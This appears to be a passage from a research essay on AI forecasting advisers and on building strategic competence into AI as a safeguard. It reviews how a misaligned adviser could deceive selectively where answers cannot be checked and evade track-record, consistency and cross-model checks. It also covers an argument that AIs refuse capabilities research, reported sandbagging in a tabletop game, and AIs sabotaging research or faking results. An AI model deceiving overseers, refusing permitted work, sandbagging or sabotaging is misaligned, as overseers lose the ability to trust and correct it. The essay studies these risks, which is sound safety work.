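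*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People would commit in advance to ignoring the forecast if a random number came up a certain way, then ask the AI to predict that case. The paper's overall assessment of this approach is pessimistic, partly because other AI systems might anticipate the forecast and act on it anyway. The answer would also be less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after the forecast is published. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

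These methods all work by changing what earns a good score, so they do little to restrain a forecaster that would accept a slightly worse score to advance another goal.

### Accurate on the test, misleading on the decision

A misaligned AI adviser would have good reason to answer most questions as accurately as it could, because people would then trust it. It might mislead them only when they asked whether to give AI systems more authority or whether to adopt a new safety measure.

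This weakens the case that overseers gain more than misaligned systems, because the adviser may fail when people most need it. Suppose honest advice would prevent one in five dangerous deployments. If in half of those cases the adviser is a copy of the misaligned system and falsely reassures people, the advice prevents only one in ten. That is barely more than the 9% that people must prevent to offset a rise in the system's chance of success from 50% to 55%. Companies should therefore avoid asking a model, or a closely related one, whether that model is safe to release.

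To mislead people selectively, a forecaster has to recognise which answers they can check. Models are already fairly good at recognising tests, but forecasting may make this easier because the question itself can show when people will be able to check the answer. If it is about 2040, for example, the model can tell that nobody will score the forecast for years.

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden divides forecasts into short-horizon (such as tomorrow's news), medium-horizon (1–12 months ahead) and long-horizon (more than a year ahead). Developers can score huge numbers of short-horizon forecasts, but a model's good record on those is weak evidence that its long-horizon forecasts are honest. Many of the most important decisions about AI depend on long-horizon forecasts.

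Finnveden suggests testing whether people notice misleading advice on medium-horizon questions, because these can be checked within a year but still require real judgment. A red team (people who deliberately look for weaknesses) would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether it fooled the people it advised.

If those people ended up with terrible forecasts, Finnveden thinks overseers should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about anything beyond the short term. It could probably also mislead them about short-term questions that were recognisably rare and important. Good forecasts would be less conclusive, because a later model might mislead people more skilfully than the red team's model did.

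The closest experiments so far are discouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

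A good record also made people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times in a row could persuade people of a false answer on the fifth question. Only 24 people faced that situation, and the experiment's participants were psychology students answering questions chosen to be difficult. An expert with time to check the facts should do better. But people who ask an AI about the next ten years are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

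The advice may also be wrong without any intention to deceive. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought uses "epistemic misalignment" for tools that lead people away from the truth without their noticing, and notes that this could happen with very long-range forecasts. For example, training a forecaster on people's ratings of its ten-year predictions might make it good at sounding convincing.

### How much a track record can show

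Suppose a forecaster is honest on 499 questions out of 500. On the other one, it reports a 5% risk of disaster when its actual estimate, which is correct, is 35%. This error of 0.3 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to its expected Brier score on that question, but only 0.09 ÷ 500 = 0.00018 to its average over all 500.

Brier scores vary a great deal from question to question because outcomes depend partly on luck. If their standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error of an average over *N* questions is 0.15/√*N*. For the dishonesty to stand out by two standard errors, overseers need

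$$N = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.15}{0.00018}\right)^2 \approx 2.8\text{ million}$$

Even this assumes that they know what an honest forecaster would have scored. No existing test has close to 2.8 million questions. Forecast-Dojo has 1,568 events, and the test in *ALPHABET* used only 230 of them. At FutureWorld's rate of 500 questions a day, collecting 2.8 million would take about 15 years.

A forecaster that lies more often is far easier to catch:

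| Questions with an error of 0.3 | Rise in average Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.00018 | 2.8 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0009 | 111,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.009 | 1,100 |
| Every question | 0.09 | 11 |

Overseers need far fewer questions to detect a dishonest forecaster if they can guess where it would lie. If they score questions about AI regulation separately, and the forecaster misleads them on one in ten of those, they need about 1,100 such questions instead of millions. If it lies on every question in some narrower group, they need only about 11. But they have to pick the right group, and enough of its questions have to resolve. Some groups may be too small for this, since a company might decide only once whether to let AI systems design their successors.

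The disaster itself would also be weak evidence of a lie, and it would come too late to serve as a warning. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so a disaster would sometimes follow an honest forecast. If overseers had thought there was a 1% chance that this forecast was a lie, the disaster should raise their estimate only to about 7%.

### Looking for contradictions

Overseers can check whether forecasts are consistent before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI adviser puts the chance of a serious AI incident by the end of next year at 5%. Asked separately, it gives a 60% chance that a company will release a certain model by the summer, and a 50% chance that such a release would lead to a serious incident by the end of that year. Those two answers imply a risk of at least 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%, which is inconsistent with the 5% forecast.

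In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten types of check for contradictions among a model's forecasts. They measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Models with fewer contradictions in their conditional probabilities tended to forecast better, with a correlation of up to 0.92. Results on other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. The checks don't require known outcomes, so the researchers also built 3,000 of them from questions that resolve in 2028.

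Honest forecasters also contradict themselves, so a contradiction is weak evidence of dishonesty. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks, such as not giving Bitcoin a better chance of passing $220,000 than $200,000. Stricter tests find more contradictions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's share returns, putting each question in a separate session. By betting against the contradictory answers, someone could guarantee a profit of about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase that profit tenfold.

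Honest mistakes should cause fewer contradictions among an AI's forecasts over time. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research finding that training on outcomes can make forecasts more consistent even when developers don't reward consistency. As honest contradictions become rarer, any that remain will deserve more suspicion.

A dishonest forecaster could still pass consistency checks. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. Similarly, an adviser could answer every question as if the world were slightly safer than it believes, lowering its 50% and 5% risk estimates together. Asking related questions in separate sessions makes this harder, because the adviser has to keep its false answers consistent without seeing the earlier ones. But it could do this by working them out each time from the same facts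 and goal.

Developers also shouldn't train a forecaster on the checks they plan to use for detecting lies. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to pass certain checks made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. A forecaster trained to pass the lie-detection checks might learn to hide its contradictions without becoming more honest.

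### Comparing different forecasters

Consistency checks can't expose a false but consistent account, but comparing it with another forecaster's might. Finnveden suggests that groups with different political affiliations could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems converge on the same answers. People who distrusted one group's system could then check it against their own.

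Checking one AI system against another works only if the two are independent. Suppose each has a 10% chance of giving a misleading answer to some question. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both mislead is 1%. If one learned from the other's output, it could be close to 10%. Many leading models learn from similar text, and some learn from one another, so their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it appears. Agreement between two copies of the same model is the weakest evidence, since they may share goals as well as mistakes.

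Comparing forecasters also improves on a track record because it can expose a single false answer. If one forecaster gives a probability of 5% and four unrelated ones give about 35%, overseers know which question to investigate without waiting for millions of outcomes. They don't yet know which forecast is right, because the odd one out may be lying or may be the only one that found an important document. A new model that forecasts much better than the others will often disagree with them, and overseers who always sided with the majority would lose the benefit of using it.

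### Reasoning that people can check

Overseers need the reasons behind each forecast to settle such a disagreement. They can then check whether the quoted facts are true, whether the forecaster left out evidence, and whether the probability follows from the reasons given. This is easier than making the forecast from scratch, and another AI can do much of the checking.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small model can help correct a larger one's forecasts, especially when it can read the larger model's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of related questions, then trained a small open model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in each group and revise the probabilities. On 1,587 new questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency among the forecasts. Without the reasoning,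 the score improved by only 2.7%.

GPT-5.1 wasn't trying to mislead the checker, though. A dishonest forecaster could choose a number for other reasons, then write an argument for it that looks sound but leaves out the evidence against it. Overseers should also look at the original forecasts before a checker reconciles them, because reconciling them could remove a contradiction that was the only sign of dishonesty.

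Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the methods that carry over from medium-horizon to long-horizon questions. People could debate a lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" and apply it to a ten-year forecast, but they would have to take on trust a 100,000-word prompt that improves the score for no known reason. He also recommends verifying that a system uses the strategy it was told to use, because its written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

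When a forecast can't be scored in time, overseers would be safer checking a fixed written argument against its sources than debating the question with the forecaster. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model was much more persuasive than a fixed message that only named an answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

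## Strategic competence as a possible safeguard

An AI that is good at strategy might be the first to notice that building a more powerful AI is a mistake. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, published in February 2026, Wei Dai uses this possibility to turn the objection around. The danger Dai has in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on. The proposal has five steps:

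1. Developers align the first AI systems of roughly human ability.
2. People make those systems competent strategists.
3. The systems realise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous, because they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to make it safe.
4. They warn people and help them plan a response.
5. People pause recursive self-improvement worldwide.

Dai warns that if the first step fails, better strategy could make it easier for the systems to take over. The proposal is meant for people who are fairly confident about aligning near-human-level AI but worry about what comes after.

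Dai had previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical competence, so that aligned systems could help people align the next generation and navigate the transition. But Dai expects that, by default, AI will be too bad at philosophy to do this, and thinks that fixing it may be too hard. Improving strategic competence poses some of the same problems, such as sparse feedback and dependence on human judges, but it may be easier because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and can build on simpler kinds that are easier to train. The proposal may also demand less of the AI, which may be able to recognize that the transition should be paused without knowing how to complete it safely.

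### Would an AI want a successor?

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, written largely for future AI systems to read, David Manheim argues that AI systems have a reason of their own to refuse any research that isn't purely for safety. He says that models that design better models are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company will discard each model once it has a better one. He adds that the company will try to give each new model goals that suit the company, so the old model can't count on its successor to share its goals.

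The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, examines the problem an AI would face in passing its goals to a more capable one. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to make more of them. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for steel. Giving them a shared score might not help. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because bending always led to paper clips in its training. The second may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. It would then make more paper clips without doing what the first AI actually values. The first AI can't copy its real goals into the new system, because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can read.

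An earlier economic model by Gans, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that a paper-clip AI might hold back because it would face the same control problem as people. Salib points out that this model made two debatable assumptions, that the AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve alignment. Salib allows for an AI that does solve alignment, and asks in what order it would gain three abilities:

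| Order in which the AI gains the abilities | What it does |
|---|---|
| Seeing the risk, improving itself, aligning successors | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Seeing the risk, aligning successors, improving itself | Waits until it can do both |
| Improving itself, seeing the risk, aligning successors | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Any order with aligning successors before seeing the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can |

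Salib thinks AI systems will most likely become able to understand the risk first, then to improve on the best AI, and last to solve alignment, because almost anyone can understand the risk, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AI progress should then level off at around the human level, at least if AI systems can influence it, and people would have time to solve alignment first. An AI that could align its successors early would be more dangerous, but Salib thinks this is likely only if alignment is easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

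A commenter on Manheim's post doubts that the AI would have to wait. An AI as good as a top human researcher could study and modify the program that produced it, or write itself a better curriculum, and might find it fairly easy to become more capable without changing its values much. With a lead of a few months over its rivals, it could proceed carefully and still take over. If so, Salib's argument would apply only to an AI that had to train its successor in the usual way.

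Agents don't automatically resist changes to their goals either. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that judged the future by the goals it would have by then might switch to goals that were easier to achieve.

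Today's models help develop AI even though they understand the risk. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily explain why a more capable AI would threaten an existing one. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Manheim concedes that his argument is unlikely to sway current systems, which have limited autonomy. It might matter more for systems that choose their own research, but there is no evidence yet that they would refuse to develop more capable AI.

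### Refusal, advice and retraining

Dai sees two problems with relying on refusal. First, AI systems may not be competent enough to refuse, like many people who work on AI capabilities. Second, refusal is a form of misalignment, because the system is not trying to do what its developers want. Companies could probably correct it with the techniques they use on other disobedient models.

An AI's well-meant refusal can look just like a hostile one. A commenter on Manheim's post describes a tabletop exercise in which the player acting as the Western AI was secretly aligned. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what the AI could do, the player announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. In another exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they too refused to improve themselves, because they didn't think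 they could control the result. People played the AIs, so the exercises are weak evidence of what real AI systems would do, but real overseers might find it just as hard to tell a well-meant refusal from a hostile one.

Dai would have the systems advise people, who would then make the decision. This avoids the problem of disobedience, but a company can train away unwelcome advice too. Another commenter on Manheim's post finds it hard to imagine a company listening to an AI researcher that called for a slowdown. The commenter thinks the best arguments might be hard for people to follow, everyone would have strong motives to continue, and managers would press staff to train the objection out of the model. A commenter on Dai's proposal fears that such training would work, leaving the model biased against accurate estimates of the risk.

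The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview almost never refused to help with AI safety research, unlike earlier models. AISI considers this an improvement, and for safety research it is. If models also stopped refusing to help with capabilities research, that would remove the protection Manheim wants.

One reply to this worry is that a model that can tell training from real use might learn to drop its objection only in training. That would be a problem for overseers, because a model that could preserve a sound objection this way could also preserve a dangerous goal. It would be safer to keep the adviser separate from the models that do the research, and to have someone other than the company train it. The company could still ignore the adviser's objections, but it couldn't quietly train them away.

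Even if an AI keeps its objection, people may not act on it. Another commenter on Dai's proposal expects that in most futures where AI systems successfully refuse to improve themselves, they can do so only because they have taken over. The first systems able to take over would be only just strong enough, so they might not be able to show people much mercy.

Salib imagines something less drastic, in which AI systems stop people from building better ones by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or faking results. Salib suggests this could prevent people from destroying themselves. But if an AI secretly sabotages its developers' work, the developers have already lost control of it and can't correct it if it has misjudged the danger. Salib also thinks AI systems could coordinate more easily than people, since they might be able to show one another their code, and at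 first there would be few of them. Easier coordination would help them keep to a pause, but also carry out a takeover.

### Can good advice stop a race?

One commenter raises a simpler objection to Dai's last step, which is that plenty of people already realise building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world to stop it.

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that AI advisers could also help with coordination. For this to work, people would have to trust the advisers, the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods, and different advisers would need enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. If runaway self-improvement is dangerous, such advisers would tell everyone. Each government would also know that its rivals were getting the same advice, and could expect them to act on it.

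How much this would help depends on how dangerous self-improvement is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and each project causes expected harm *r* to both players. If neither starts, both get zero. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. But if either project would set off the same single disaster, the second project adds no harm and each player gets 1 − *r*.

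| Harm *r* | If the harms add up | If either project would set off the same disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 0.75 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Both start, or neither does |

When the harms add up and *r* is 0.75, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 0.25 from its own project whatever the other does, but loses 0.75 from the other's. If an adviser confirms the figure of 0.75, both players will still start their projects. If it convinces them that the true figure is 1.5, each will stop even without an agreement, because it will expect its own project to do it more harm than good.

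With a single shared disaster and *r* at 1.5, neither player wants to start alone, but each may as well start if the other does. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one will light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without. Shared advice could make a real difference here, because each tenant mainly needs to know that the other will stop.

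Rivals who agreed on the danger would still want to check that the others had slowed down. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and countries took decades to build the systems that verify arms treaties. A competent AI strategist might do more good by working out how rivals could inspect one another's data centres without revealing their secrets than by repeating warnings about the danger.

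People also disagree about the danger more than the objection implies. Conitzer describes a workshop in October 2026 where a group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they were imagining quite different outcomes. Good strategic analysis could help a group like this work out which outcomes are likely, and so which conditions matter.

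However, a competent adviser might not recommend a pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the available kinds of restraint can be worse than carrying on, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. For example, a pause that only the most careful companies observed could let the least careful take the lead. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to argue for a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust them. Anyone who improves AI strategy in the hope of getting a pause would therefore need to avoid training the system to argue for one, for example by training it on strategic problems unrelated to AI before asking it about self-improvement.

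### Four kinds of AI

Suppose a company asks its best AI to design a successor within a month. An aligned and competent AI notices that the company's tests couldn't detect a change in the successor's goals. It tells the board, recommends a delay, and suggests how the company and its rivals could check that they were all waiting. Dai hopes for this outcome, although the board may still decide to go ahead.

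An aligned but incompetent AI wants the same things for people but wrongly believes that the tests are good enough, so it builds the successor, which may not share its good intentions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) formalizes this problem. An agent that is imperfect at choosing the best action can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, but limited knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. For example, if each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 60%. Anthropic also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors.

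A misaligned and incompetent AI might also build the successor without realising that doing so threatens its own goals. People could then face a system that is just as hostile and more capable. Or the AI might try to seize control too early and fail, which would at least give people a warning. A commenter on Manheim's post expects that the first systems to try this will be those that most overestimate their chances. Another replies that developers' ability to stop such attempts may also be declining, so the first attempt they fail to block may well succeed.

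A misaligned but competent AI may also recommend a delay, because the successor would threaten its goals too. It may give the same reasons as the aligned AI did, so the company can't tell from the advice which kind of AI it has. The misaligned AI could use the pause to learn how to align a successor with itself. One commenter imagines it disguising parts of that problem as pure mathematics to get people to solve them. The pause would also give people time to solve alignment, but it would help them less if they left the research to the AI.

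To see how much depends on alignment, suppose the risk of catastrophe in each case is as follows. The figures are made up.

| | Incompetent | Competent |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30% | 15% |
| Misaligned | 40% | 60% |

Making the AI a better strategist removes 15 percentage points of risk if it is aligned and adds 20 if it isn't. If *a* is the chance that it is aligned, the training breaks even when

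$$15a = 20(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 57\%$$

If people follow the aligned system's advice only half the time, the benefit falls to 7.5 points, and developers need to be about 73% sure the system is aligned.

The answer also depends on how a misaligned strategist uses a pause. If its reluctance to build a successor gives people enough extra time to bring the 60% down to 45%, the original break-even point falls from 57% to 25%. Developers could make that reduction more likely by keeping the AI out of alignment research during the pause, or by having people check all of its work there, but this would slow their own research.
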